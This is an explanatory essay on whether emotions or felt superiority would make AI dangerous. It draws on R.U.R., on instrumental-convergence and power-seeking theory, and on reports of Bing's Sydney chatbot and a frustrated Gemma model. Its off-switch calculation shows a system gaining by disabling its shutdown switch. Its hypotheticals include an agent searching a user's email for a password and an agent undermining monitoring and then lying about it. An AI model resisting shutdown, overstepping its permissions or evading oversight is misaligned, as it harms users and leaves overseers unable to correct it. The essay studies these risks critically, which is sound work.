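# Would emotions, self-awareness or a sense of superiority make AI systems more dangerous?

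## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software for work that would otherwise require human intelligence. A common fear is that an AI with emotions, self-awareness and a creative mind would compare itself with its owners, conclude that it is superior, and stop taking orders. On this view, a computer that only calculates remains a tool. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, calls the leap from machine consciousness to human doom a media trope, and notes that there is little data and few solid arguments on the question.

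The fear is easier to examine as a chain of separate claims. In its full form the superiority argument has five premises:

1. The AI system has emotions, creativity and a self-model, meaning a part of its picture of the world that represents the system itself.
2. These traits make it compare itself with humans.
3. It concludes from the comparison that it is superior.
4. That conclusion gives it a motive to dominate humans, or to refuse subordination to them.
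5. The system is capable enough to turn the motive into conflict.

Creativity here means producing useful ideas or plans that nobody supplied. In the argument, it gives the system something to be proud of and later helps it find a way to act. The self-model supplies the system's side of the comparison. Emotions make the result matter to the system, since a spreadsheet can also rank two columns, but the ranking doesn't lead it to act.

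Each step can fail even if the ones before it hold. A comparison may give mixed results, and "superior" may mean more able, worth more or more likely to win a fight. A chess master who knows she can beat all her pupils does not usually want to rule them. *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who traces the rebellious impulse to emotions that humans evolved for "tribal politics". The probabilities of the steps also multiply, so a chain of plausible steps is less likely to hold than it seems. As an illustration, someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, granted the ones before it, should give the whole chain about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power).

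### The reverse inference

Many people also conclude that a machine without feelings or a self is safe. According to VanRullen, the underlying intuition is that conscious beings are free and beyond our control, whereas unconscious machines are not.

The five premises do not show that an AI system without emotions, a self-model or creativity would have no motive for conflict. They describe one way conflict could arise, and there may be others. The conclusion needs a sixth premise, that these traits are the *only* source of such a motive. A well-known rival to that premise is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources.

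The chance of conflict is the chance of conflict through felt superiority plus the chance of conflict by any other route. Proof that a system feels nothing might bring the first number close to zero, but it would not change the second. VanRullen quotes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that makes the same point. Someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race, then learns that the running program will also be conscious. Russell thinks the prediction should not change at all. By the same reasoning, it should not change if they learn that the program is *not* conscious.

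Critics can make a similar error. Showing that machines will never feel proud would refute the superiority argument, but it would not show that machines are safe.

### An early full statement: R.U.R.

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", contains nearly the whole argument. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial workers on an island. The workers are flesh rather than metal. The factory mixes them from a paste and weaves their nerves and veins in a spinning mill.

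At first the robots fit the comforting picture. Domin, the general manager, tells a visitor that they have "an enormously developed intelligence, but they have no soul", in Paul Selver's English translation. To prove it, he tells one robot to take another, the typist Sulla, away for dissection. Sulla doesn't object, and knows only that she would "cease to move".

The visitor is Helena Glory, who has come on behalf of a league that wants to liberate the robots. She stays, marries Domin, and over several years begs the company's Dr Gall to give the robots souls. Gall says he can change only a bodily counterpart of the soul, and he secretly alters what he calls their irritability. Helena thought that robots a little more like people would understand people and so could not hate them. Domin replies that nobody can hate man as much as man does. In David Wyllie's fuller translation, Helena also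 admits that she had been afraid of the robots. Gall's change was a safety measure based on the theory that feeling makes a machine kinder, which still has defenders.

Radius is one of the altered robots. Helena has placed him in the library so that he can read everything, and after he smashes some statues she asks him why he hates people. In Selver's version he replies that humans are not as strong or as skilful as robots. *The Phenomenology of Robots* (Kinyon, 1999) prints the Czech lines beside Kinyon's own translation, and they don't mention strength. In the Czech, Radius says that humans are less capable and only give orders, while robots do everything. He wants no master. Helena promises that nobody would command him and that he would be like the humans, an offer missing from Selver's text. He answers that he wants to be master of others. She suggests putting him in charge of other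 robots, and he says, "I want to be master over people."

That exchange contains premises 2 to 4, and Kinyon finds the self-model of premise 1 in its grammar. Czech speakers can leave out the word for "I", *já*, because the verb ending already shows the subject. Radius leaves it out when he refuses a master and when he asks to be master of others, and first says it when he claims mastery over humans.

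Gall confesses when the robots revolt and surround the house. He says they have stopped being machines and hate everything human. In Selver's English translation, he also says "They're already aware of their superiority", while Wyllie's has "aware of their strength". The Czech word, *převaha*, can mean being superior or having the upper hand, as an army does. So the play's key line does not settle whether the robots think they are better than people or have only noticed that they would win. An argument that relies on the word "superiority" has the same ambiguity.

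Čapek also has a character, the business manager Busman, raise the objection. When Busman learns that Gall altered only a few hundred robots over three years, he says that this is one in a million and so of no consequence. He blames the disaster on the number of robots. In his view, it was bound to happen once they were stronger than people, and the company sped it up because the whole world kept ordering more. Busman thus drops premises 1 to 4 and keeps only the fifth. His arithmetic is not conclusive, since a few hundred leaders may be enough. Radius leads the robots gathered outside the house, and Gall's best altered robot, Damon, went to a firm in Le Havre, where the robots' first organisation appears. Čapek does not settle which explanation is right.

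In the last act, the robots have killed everyone except Alquist, a builder, and he asks them why. One robot says they wanted to be like people. Radius says they wanted to live and were more capable. Another says, in Wyllie's version, "You gave us weapons. We had to become the masters." In the story, people had indeed armed the robots against rioting workers, and governments had then made soldiers of them. In the most famous reply, Damon tells Alquist that anyone who wants to be like people must kill and rule, and adds, "Read history." English readers have often met this as a speech by Radius, because Selver cut Damon from the play and, as Kinyon points out, gave some of his lines to Radius.

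Gall blamed a feeling of superiority, whereas Damon describes imitation. The robots took humans as their model, looked up how humans behave, and did the same. A machine could do this without feeling proud. The play isn't evidence about real machines, and Čapek said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", a remark quoted in Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. But some real machines now learn how to behave from human books.

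### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. It produces sentences by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, which no programmer sets by hand.

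Training sets the model's parameters. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of mostly human writing and predicts the next token at each position. The training program compares each prediction with the token that actually follows. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The error is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. In VanRullen's summary, the model learns to represent tokens through their statistical relations with other tokens.

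Learning how anger works helps a model predict what an angry character will say next. The same is true of pride and of speeches by rebelling robots, which also appear in the human writing that developers use for training. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a tyrant's monologue as readily as it will continue a recipe.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Developers usually add a stage in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of research by the company that makes the Claude models, describes how training pushes a model to act like a character with human-like characteristics. Developers also connect these models to other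 software, so that the character can send messages, run programs and spend money as well as talk. Premise 5 begins to apply at this point.

Because of this history, a model's remarks about itself are hard to interpret. If a model writes that it is superior to humans, the sentence alone does not show whether the model is reporting something about its internal workings or continuing a kind of text that appeared many times in its training data.

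Researchers therefore also examine what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it produces a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, from which it computes its output. *How emotions affect LLMs*, an explanation by Luo Lab, a Stanford neuroscience laboratory, points out that all of a model's parts and their interactions are visible, unlike those of a brain. To find a direction associated with fear, researchers can record the activations while a model reads many passages about frightened people, do the same for calm passages, and subtract the calm average from the fearful one. The resulting list of numbers, *v*, marks that direction. Steering means adding it to the activations *h* while the model runs, so that they become *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. If the model's decisions change, the direction has some influence on behaviour and doesn't merely reflect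 the topic of the passages. Setting α too high can garble the output.

VanRullen defines value alignment as ensuring that a system's objectives, including internal or intermediate ones, conform to a chosen set of ethical, moral or legal principles. This definition does not mention feelings. A system can pursue the wrong objective without having any, and having them would not in principle prevent it from pursuing the right one.

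### Felt and functional, intrinsic and instrumental

"Emotion" in premise 1 can mean two things. A felt emotion is an experience, such as the dread of someone waiting for a medical result. A functional emotion is an internal state that affects behaviour as an emotion does in people, whether or not anything is felt. For example, a program has a functional emotion if repeated failure puts it in a state resembling desperation and that state leads it to cut corners. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) report that the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts that influence its behaviour. This finding is about function and leaves open whether the model feels anything.

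The same divide appears in Čapek's play. Gall wants to give the robots pain nerves because they keep breaking their fingers in the machinery, and he calls pain "an automatic protection against damage". A reflex without suffering would give the same protection. Later he pricks the robot Radius with a needle, threatens him with death and listens to his heart. He learns a good deal about how Radius reacts, but he still cannot answer when Helena asks whether Radius has a soul.

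The superiority argument relies mostly on the functional sense. A state that operates like resentment will drive behaviour like resentment, and the harm to people is much the same whether or not the system feels it. Whether the system feels anything matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it, but that is a separate question.

"Self-awareness" likewise has two senses. It can mean phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee, or it can mean having a self-model, which is a representation of oneself. A robot vacuum cleaner that marks its own position on a map of the flat and returns to its dock when its battery runs low has a small self-model, but hardly anyone thinks it has experiences. A newborn baby may well be the opposite case, with plenty of experience and little idea of itself. VanRullen treats a language model's use of "I" as superficial,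 since the training objectives encourage it, and holds that any deeper self-awareness comes down to phenomenal consciousness. That may be right about self-awareness in the full sense, but premise 2 requires less. To compare itself with humans, a system must represent both itself and them, and the vacuum cleaner shows that even a very simple system can represent itself.

Premise 4 depends on whether a motive is intrinsic or instrumental. An intrinsic motive is wanting something for its own sake, as when a candidate runs for mayor because she enjoys being in charge. An instrumental motive is wanting something because it helps to reach another goal, as when her opponent runs because he wants the bridge repaired. The two may behave identically during the campaign, but they can be told apart if the further goal is achieved some other way. If the council repairs the bridge, he can drop out, but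 she will stay in the race.

Helena unknowingly puts Radius to this test. She offers him freedom from orders, then authority over other robots, and he refuses both because he wants mastery over people. Kinyon, reading the scene through the philosopher Hegel, takes him to be after recognition and pure prestige, which is about as intrinsic as a motive can be. The most natural reading of the other robot's line, "You gave us weapons", is that the robots took power because armed servants who stop obeying cannot expect their masters to leave them alone. The superiority argument predicts machines like Radius, but a machine could share the other robot's motive without having any opinion of its own worth.

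## How a system without feelings could still seek power

In *R.U.R.*, the robot who says "You gave us weapons" has a motive that requires no pride. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue more generally that almost any task can give a system good reason to keep itself running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals. In their view, this is true even if the system feels nothing and has never compared itself with a human.

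### The chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm unless its designers take great care. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute lecture from March 2008, makes the case with the example of a chess-playing robot.

Omohundro's chess-playing robot takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, which is all he means by intelligence. It can't play chess if it is unplugged, so letting someone unplug it is about the worst thing it could do by its own standard. More computing power would improve its play, which gives it a reason to break into other machines and copy itself. It also has a reason to protect its goal from being changed. An agent that loves books would resist a change that made it burn them, because the change would lead to fewer books. The robot behaves like "a human sociopath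 obsessed with playing chess", though it bears nobody any ill will.

He calls these tendencies drives. His list includes modelling and improving oneself, guarding one's goals, protecting oneself, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. He defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and much of the later dispute is about how hard it would be to counteract them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces self-protection to a single conditional: if a system's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off would stop it from playing, then it should try to stay on.

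Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests hunger or fear. He compares the behavior to filing a tax return. Most people have a reason to file, since not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. In the same way, the chess robot has a reason to protect its plug, because it can't play chess without power.

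An unfeeling system could still adopt something that functions like an emotion, such as vindictiveness, because it calculates that doing so would help it. Omohundro normally expects a system to keep its goals unchanged, but he mentions an exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent may gain by adding a taste for retribution to its own goals and letting its opponents see it, because they will then be more reluctant to harm it.

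Omohundro also argues that advanced systems would come to pursue goals single-mindedly because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would, he says, remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function. Bostrom objects that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney is also sceptical of Omohundro's argument, although his paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) assumes a utility function for the sake of analysis.

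### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom divides the argument into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A system could be brilliant at all three and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

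Bostrom gives two reasons why even a sufficiently intelligent system might not act morally. Beliefs alone may not motivate anyone, as David Hume held, so the system could know what is right and still not do it. Or, if moral truths do move everyone who fully grasps them, the system could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system has no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about which goals are possible, not which ones real systems will have.

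People usually cite the thesis to argue that intelligent machines won't necessarily be kind, but it counts equally against premise 4 of the superiority argument. If intelligence doesn't bring any particular final goal with it, it doesn't bring a wish to rule. A system could know that it outperforms every human and still not want to rule them.

The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these would help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom names five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and more resources. Humans often value survival for its own sake. A machine might not, but it would still have reason to survive, because a future goal is easier to reach if the machine is still there to work on it.

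Software may have more reason to preserve its goal than the computer it runs on. If a program can copy itself, it has little reason to defend any one computer, as long as some copy with the same goal keeps running. Seeking to survive, in this argument, is therefore quite different from fearing death as a person does.

Bostrom gives the example of a system whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi. With more matter and energy, it could calculate more digits. Human beings, he writes, "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". The system would cooperate with people only as long as doing so produced more digits than not cooperating.

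This route doesn't need the second, third or fourth of the superiority argument's five premises, which are a comparison of worth, a conclusion about rank and a desire to dominate. It does need the fifth, since a system too weak to resist anyone can't start a conflict, whatever its reasons. From the first premise, it needs no emotions, only a limited model of itself and enough creativity to find a plan that nobody supplied. The system must still compare itself with humans to judge whether resistance would succeed, but this is a comparison of strength, which Čapek's word *převaha* could also mean.

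### The off switch as a sum

Suppose a system scores 1 if it finishes its only task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 5 percent chance that somebody will switch it off first, and otherwise it is sure to succeed. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. If it first disables the switch, its expected score is 1. These calculations include no feelings and no opinion of the person who might use the switch, but a system that picks the action with the higher expected score will still disable it, unless something in its goal counts against doing so.

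The calculation can easily favour leaving the switch alone. Let *p* be the chance of a shutdown, *V* the value of the task and *c* the value the system loses, by its own standard, in disabling the switch. Disabling it is worthwhile only if *pV* is greater than *c*. If disabling the switch lowers the chance of finishing by six percentage points, the expected score is 0.94 and the system does better to continue its task. If the attempt would probably alert the staff and raise the chance of a shutdown to 20 percent, the expected score falls to 0.80. A weak system may therefore leave the switch alone for the same reason that a stronger one disables it, so the weak system's good behaviour is poor evidence of how the stronger one would behave.

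Designers can also change what the system values. A penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch lowers the score for disabling it to 0.9, below the 0.95 for leaving it alone. But if the task is worth 10, disabling the switch gains 0.5, and the same penalty is too small. Designers could instead give the system the full score of 1 whenever someone switches it off, so that it gains nothing by resisting. But if the task succeeds only 90 percent of the time, working is worth 0.9 and shutdown is worth 1, so the system has a reason to get itself switched off. These problems don't rule out a safe goal, but the penalty or reward has to be the right size.

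Many everyday goals make *c* large. In *Instrumental Divergence*, a detailed critique of Bostrom, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or upgrading its own mind would delay the delivery. Bostrom's counterexample is a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to keep checking the count forever, as long as the checks cost it nothing it cares about. He also expects the cost of gathering resources to fall as technology improves. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so claiming that a superintelligent machine's costs will be low already assumes something about its desires.

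### Counting goals

The calculation above covers one goal, but in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove something about most goals. Some researchers had predicted that intelligent machines would seek power, and others had dismissed the prediction as a projection of human instincts onto software. The paper's argument is based on a mathematical description of the machine's surroundings rather than on instincts.

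Suppose a system has two buttons. The left one leads to outcome A, which might be shutdown. The right one lets the system choose later among outcomes B, C and D. Since nobody knows what the system values, we can draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, so each outcome has a 1/4 chance of being the best, and the chance that the best one is behind the right button is 3/4. With 99 outcomes behind that button, the chance would be 99 percent.

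The rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The left button is best in the six where A gets the 4, and the right button is best in the other 18. Swapping the rewards of A and B turns any arrangement that favours left into one that favours right, so left can't be best in more than half of them. Turner and colleagues use the same kind of swap to prove a general result for Markov decision processes, which model a world as a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards for being in each state. They show that, under certain conditions, if the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, then for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

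One definition of a state's power is the average reward that an ideal planner could obtain from that state onward, taken over possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state that leaves a free choice between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3. By this definition, an agent seeks power when it keeps its options open.

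Such models typically represent shutdown as a state with no exit. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends permanently if a ghost catches the player, whereas a player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. For most ways of assigning rewards, an ideal player that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids immediate death. Most of those rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score, and the player does not need to feel fear to avoid the ghosts.

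The result covers ideal players in finite worlds that they can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely ideal, but Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over. Power-seeking in their sense includes running from a ghost to keep options open, which is very different from controlling the ghosts. They say they do not yet understand formally when such power-seeking takes power away from others.

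### Where the goals come from

Gallow also assumes that an agent's desires are random, but gets much less alarming results. In a single decision between two acts, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with the 3/4 above, because the right button's advantage came entirely from the chance to choose later. If the button instead gave B, C or D by lottery, with no later choice, the system would compare the reward for A with the average reward for the other three. If the distribution is symmetric, the average is higher half the time, so the probability of choosing the right button drops from 3/4 to 1/2.

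Gallow accepts that advantage. He finds that even agents with random desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep their present desires in many simple decisions, and to favour acts that allow more choices later. The second tendency is the closest to Bostrom's list, and it is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

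Having more choices can make an agent less likely to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent can end the game and certainly stay alive, or it can play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up many more possible plans, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Similarly, killing all humans might leave a machine with fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing new decisions on it. Gallow also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

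The philosopher David Thorstad objects more strongly to the assumption that goals are random. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) imagines someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the moral values of the four acts are shuffled at random, something other than helping ranks highest three times out of four. The arithmetic is the same as for the two buttons, but nobody would use it to predict how a halfway decent person will behave. Developers don't choose goals by shuffling either. Thorstad argues that if the conclusion is meant to apply to real machines, someone has to show that developers will fail to train them towards acceptable goals.

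He also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can enter but never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One response is that a sophisticated system would regard all those states as much like being off. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its force too. The other response is to accept that machines would head for Dreamland, which would give developers an easy way to stop them.

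An agent may not seek power even when power would help it achieve one of its goals. Thorstad has uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* likewise argues that agents have multiple goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. An agent that does seek some power may still not seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, just as most people who want a pay rise don't want to rule the world.

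These objections seriously weaken the theorem as a forecast. The 3/4 is a share of hypothetical goals, and it gives a probability about a real machine only if that machine's goal was in effect picked at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that one without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. In an online exchange about his paper, Gallow likewise said that his probability distribution over desires was the right thing to object to, and asked which distribution his critics would use instead.

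The off-switch calculation is less open to this objection, because it doesn't draw a goal from any distribution. A system with a given task and no competing consideration has an incentive to avoid being switched off. It is still unknown how many real systems have such goals, and the facts about training give evidence both ways. Companies train agents to finish tasks, which an agent can't do once it is switched off, but they also train agents to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. Only evidence about actual systems can show whether they stop or keep working when the two conflict.

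Tarsney carefully defends a limited version of the claim that agents with many different goals would seek power. He calls a goal convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. He draws the final goals from distributions that treat all outcomes alike and rule out no set of preferences in advance. Power passes this test, and he concludes that the old claim contains "at least an element of truth". But he also proves that not every pair of options can be ranked by power. Suppose one action guarantees a choice between two outcomes, and another gives an even chance of choosing among a hundred or getting stuck with one. Which action is better depends on the agent's goal. The gamble is better if only a rare outcome would satisfy the goal, and the guarantee is better if most outcomes would.

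Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Leaving aside any drawbacks of gaining that power, an option that lets an agent bring about any outcome it likes is at least as good for any goal as an option that offers only some of those outcomes, so the argument does not depend on which goals are common. He is unsure how much weight the wider argument for catastrophe deserves, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train bad tendencies out of a system.

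### Telling one motive from another

Suppose an agent working on an assigned task weakens the monitoring its developers rely on, then falsely denies it. Instrumental convergence would explain this, since monitoring can get in the way of a task, but there are other possible explanations. The agent may have misread what its instructions allowed. Or training may have rewarded pushing past obstacles so often that the agent did it out of something like habit, without a plan. The false denial might have served the task, or the agent might often make false statements anyway.

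To tell these apart, researchers would have to vary the circumstances, as the repaired bridge did for the two candidates for mayor. An agent that weakens monitoring only when monitoring blocks its task probably has an instrumental motive. If it does so when it has nothing to gain, the cause is something else, perhaps a habit or a dislike of supervision. Such behaviour doesn't require a sense of superiority, though the behaviour alone can't rule one out.

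### What the argument still presupposes

Omohundro and Bostrom assume a system that has goals. Gallow asks why a machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, like most existing technology. Tarsney accepts that highly capable systems may not have to be agents, and that a language model isn't much of an agent on its own. He expects people to build agents anyway, because agents can replace human labour. An agent built on a language model has a goal in the relevant sense, because it keeps adjusting its actions until it reaches a certain result.

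The system must also be able to plan. The chess robot protects its plug only if it can predict that being unplugged would stop it from playing chess and identify an available action that would prevent this. Thorstad suspects that many models of power-seeking are inconsistent about the machine's abilities, because they assume it is wise enough to defeat humanity but too simple to weigh any reason against doing so. Bostrom could answer that a system may understand those reasons and give them no weight, but finding out whether training produces such a system would again require studying actual machines.

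Finally, the system needs some representation of its own future. An ordinary chess program represents only the board and the pieces, so it will look twenty moves ahead to save its king but do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. The 5 percent in the off-switch sum is the system's estimate of what will happen to it, and a system without any such estimate cannot do the sum.

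## What emotions would do to a machine's behaviour

The instrumental argument applies even to a system with no emotions, so how emotions would change the danger is a separate question. The superiority argument rests on the assumption that emotions would make a machine more dangerous, but some researchers think they would make it safer. Both views depend on how an emotion affects the system that has it.

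### The parts of an emotion

An emotion starts with an appraisal, a judgement of what a situation means for whoever is in it. This includes whether the situation is new, whether it matters, who caused it and whether anything can be done about it. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) point out that the same event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent, depending on how each appraises it.

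The resulting state has a valence (how good or bad it is) and an arousal (how intense it is). It also includes a sense of control, which researchers often call dominance, though the term doesn't mean ruling over anyone. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, but an angry person usually feels more able to do something about the threat. Emotions also make certain actions more likely. Fear makes people more likely to flee, anger to confront the threat, and guilt to make amends.

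A robot lawnmower could have all five parts without feeling anything. If a dog ran in front of it, its software could classify the dog as a moving obstacle (appraisal), mark the situation as bad for the mowing (valence), check the sensors more often (arousal), lower its estimate of how well the usual manoeuvres will work (sense of control) and become more likely to back away (tendency to act).

Some real machines come close to this. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes humanoid iCub robots that do less and move more cautiously as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed a state labelled anxiety. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes a fuller design in which unmet needs and memories of similar situations together push a system towards a broad policy, such as approaching or fleeing. The system gets only a hunch from these memories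 and doesn't recall the episodes behind it. The design deliberately leaves out features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as representations of the system's own internal states. Borotschnig claims that emotion-like control can work without those features, but not that their absence rules out experience.

Goldenberg and Gross don't think emotion requires feeling either, or even a body. They would say a system had emotions if it interpreted situations flexibly and its interpretations temporarily reorganised its processing, for example by narrowing its attention and speeding up its decisions. A group of people facing a common threat can meet this standard, although it has no single body.

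In their view, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion representations, does not. Each step of its computation has the same fixed structure whatever emotion is active, and the representations may only be learned concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though they note that it can draw on emotion representations from earlier in a text, which may have some of the same effects. A lasting state could still matter for safety, because an emotion that reorganised a system for an hour would affect everything it did in that hour, while a representation that comes and goes with each passage might not.

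### Wanting and feeling

The science writer Michael Chorost has argued that machines without feelings are harmless. In his Slate essay *The Philosophical Argument Against A.I. Killing Us All* (2016), he reasons that a machine can't threaten anyone unless it wants something, because it has to keep going when people resist, and that it can't want anything unless it feels. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that had just beaten a Go champion, which took no pleasure in winning and couldn't ask to play chess instead.

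Chorost argues that once a machine can feel and wants something, humans can reward and punish it, so it will need a moral sense to get by in a world that humans dominate. By the time it can imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, he argues, it will know that this would be wrong. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I.*, quotes Chorost and includes the point among four reasons to doubt that AI will destroy humanity. Shermer writes that if a computer "wants" to do something, it has emotions.

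A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating when the room cools to 19, and nobody thinks it minds the cold. It is harmless, as Chorost would predict, but that is because it has only one response and would do nothing if someone cut the wire to the boiler.

A chess program has far more responses. Its opponent tries to stop it, and it counters each attempt, often with a move its programmers would never have found. Chorost says a dangerous machine would have to imagine counteractions and want to carry them out. The chess program finds them and carries them out without wanting anything in his sense. It is harmless because it can only make moves on a board.

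An agent built on a language model has no such limit. Suppose a user asks one to book a flight. The airline's website rejects the payment, so the agent tries another site, and when that site asks for a login, the agent searches the user's private email for a password. It keeps the same aim while changing its methods, which is the only role wanting played in Chorost's argument. The user may well object to the email search, and the agent didn't need to feel any desire for the flight to carry it out.

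Chorost's argument uses "want" in two senses. If wanting includes feeling by definition, machines without feelings want nothing, but they can still pursue an aim against resistance. If wanting only means pursuing an aim, they can want things too. Neither sense makes both of Chorost's claims true. He could reply that the flight was the user's idea, and that a machine without feelings would never start a project of its own. He may be right, but a machine can still cause trouble while carrying out someone else's project if it chooses how to do so.

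A separate weakness in Chorost's account of machines that feel is that punishment restrains a machine only as long as people are strong enough to punish it. Chorost borrows from the philosopher Peter Singer the idea that reasoning tends to widen morality. A chief who takes more nuts than everyone else has to give reasons, and bad reasons eventually cause a revolt. But the chief, too, has to listen only if a revolt might succeed. A machine that dreaded punishment and could disable the people responsible for it would have one more reason to do so than a machine that dreaded nothing.

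### Fear, anger and resentment

Critics of emotional machines expect them to be volatile. A system that resists shutdown only for the sake of its task should stop once resisting harms the task more than it helps. Angry people often keep fighting even when it does more harm than good, and resentment can last for years after the offence. The philosophical preprint *… But People Will Never Forget How You Made Them Feel* (2026) adds that a superintelligent machine with feelings might have emotions about its emotions, in more layers than humans could follow, leaving us like a three-year-old trying to console her mother after a break-up.

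The best-known example of apparent volatility is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. LAist reported that it turned belligerent after the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien asked whether Microsoft should shut it down because of its many errors. It called him ugly, short and overweight and, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), then compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Fortune (2023) reported that it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him.

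Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, attributed the odd replies to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of what it was answering. Microsoft also said the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explains Bing Chat's bizarre behavior*. The company then limited each conversation to six turns.

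The attack on O'Brien looks like anger at a threat, as the critics would predict. But the model may only have been continuing a quarrel in the way it had learned from human writing, and the transcripts can't show whether an anger-like state produced the insults. They also can't show what such a state would have led to in a system with more power, because the chatbot could do little except search and write.

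Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models a range of tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A separate language model rated 4,000 responses from each model for frustration, on a scale from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Google's Gemma 3 27B reached 5 or higher over 70 percent of the time. Every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1 percent of the time. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth.

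Gemma apologised, gave up and called its own performance "absolutely abysmal", which is nearly the opposite of claiming superiority. Soligo and colleagues worry that distressed models will abandon their tasks, and they mention reports of Gemini deleting a whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. Such behaviour is a real problem, but it looks more like despair than rivalry with humans.

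Much of the difference between models comes from the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, Gemma and two other model families showed similar levels of frustration. The training raised the level in Gemma and lowered it in the others. The researchers then paired 280 frustrated answers with calm answers to the same questions and trained Gemma to prefer the calm ones. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, and Gemma's mathematics and reasoning scores did not suffer.

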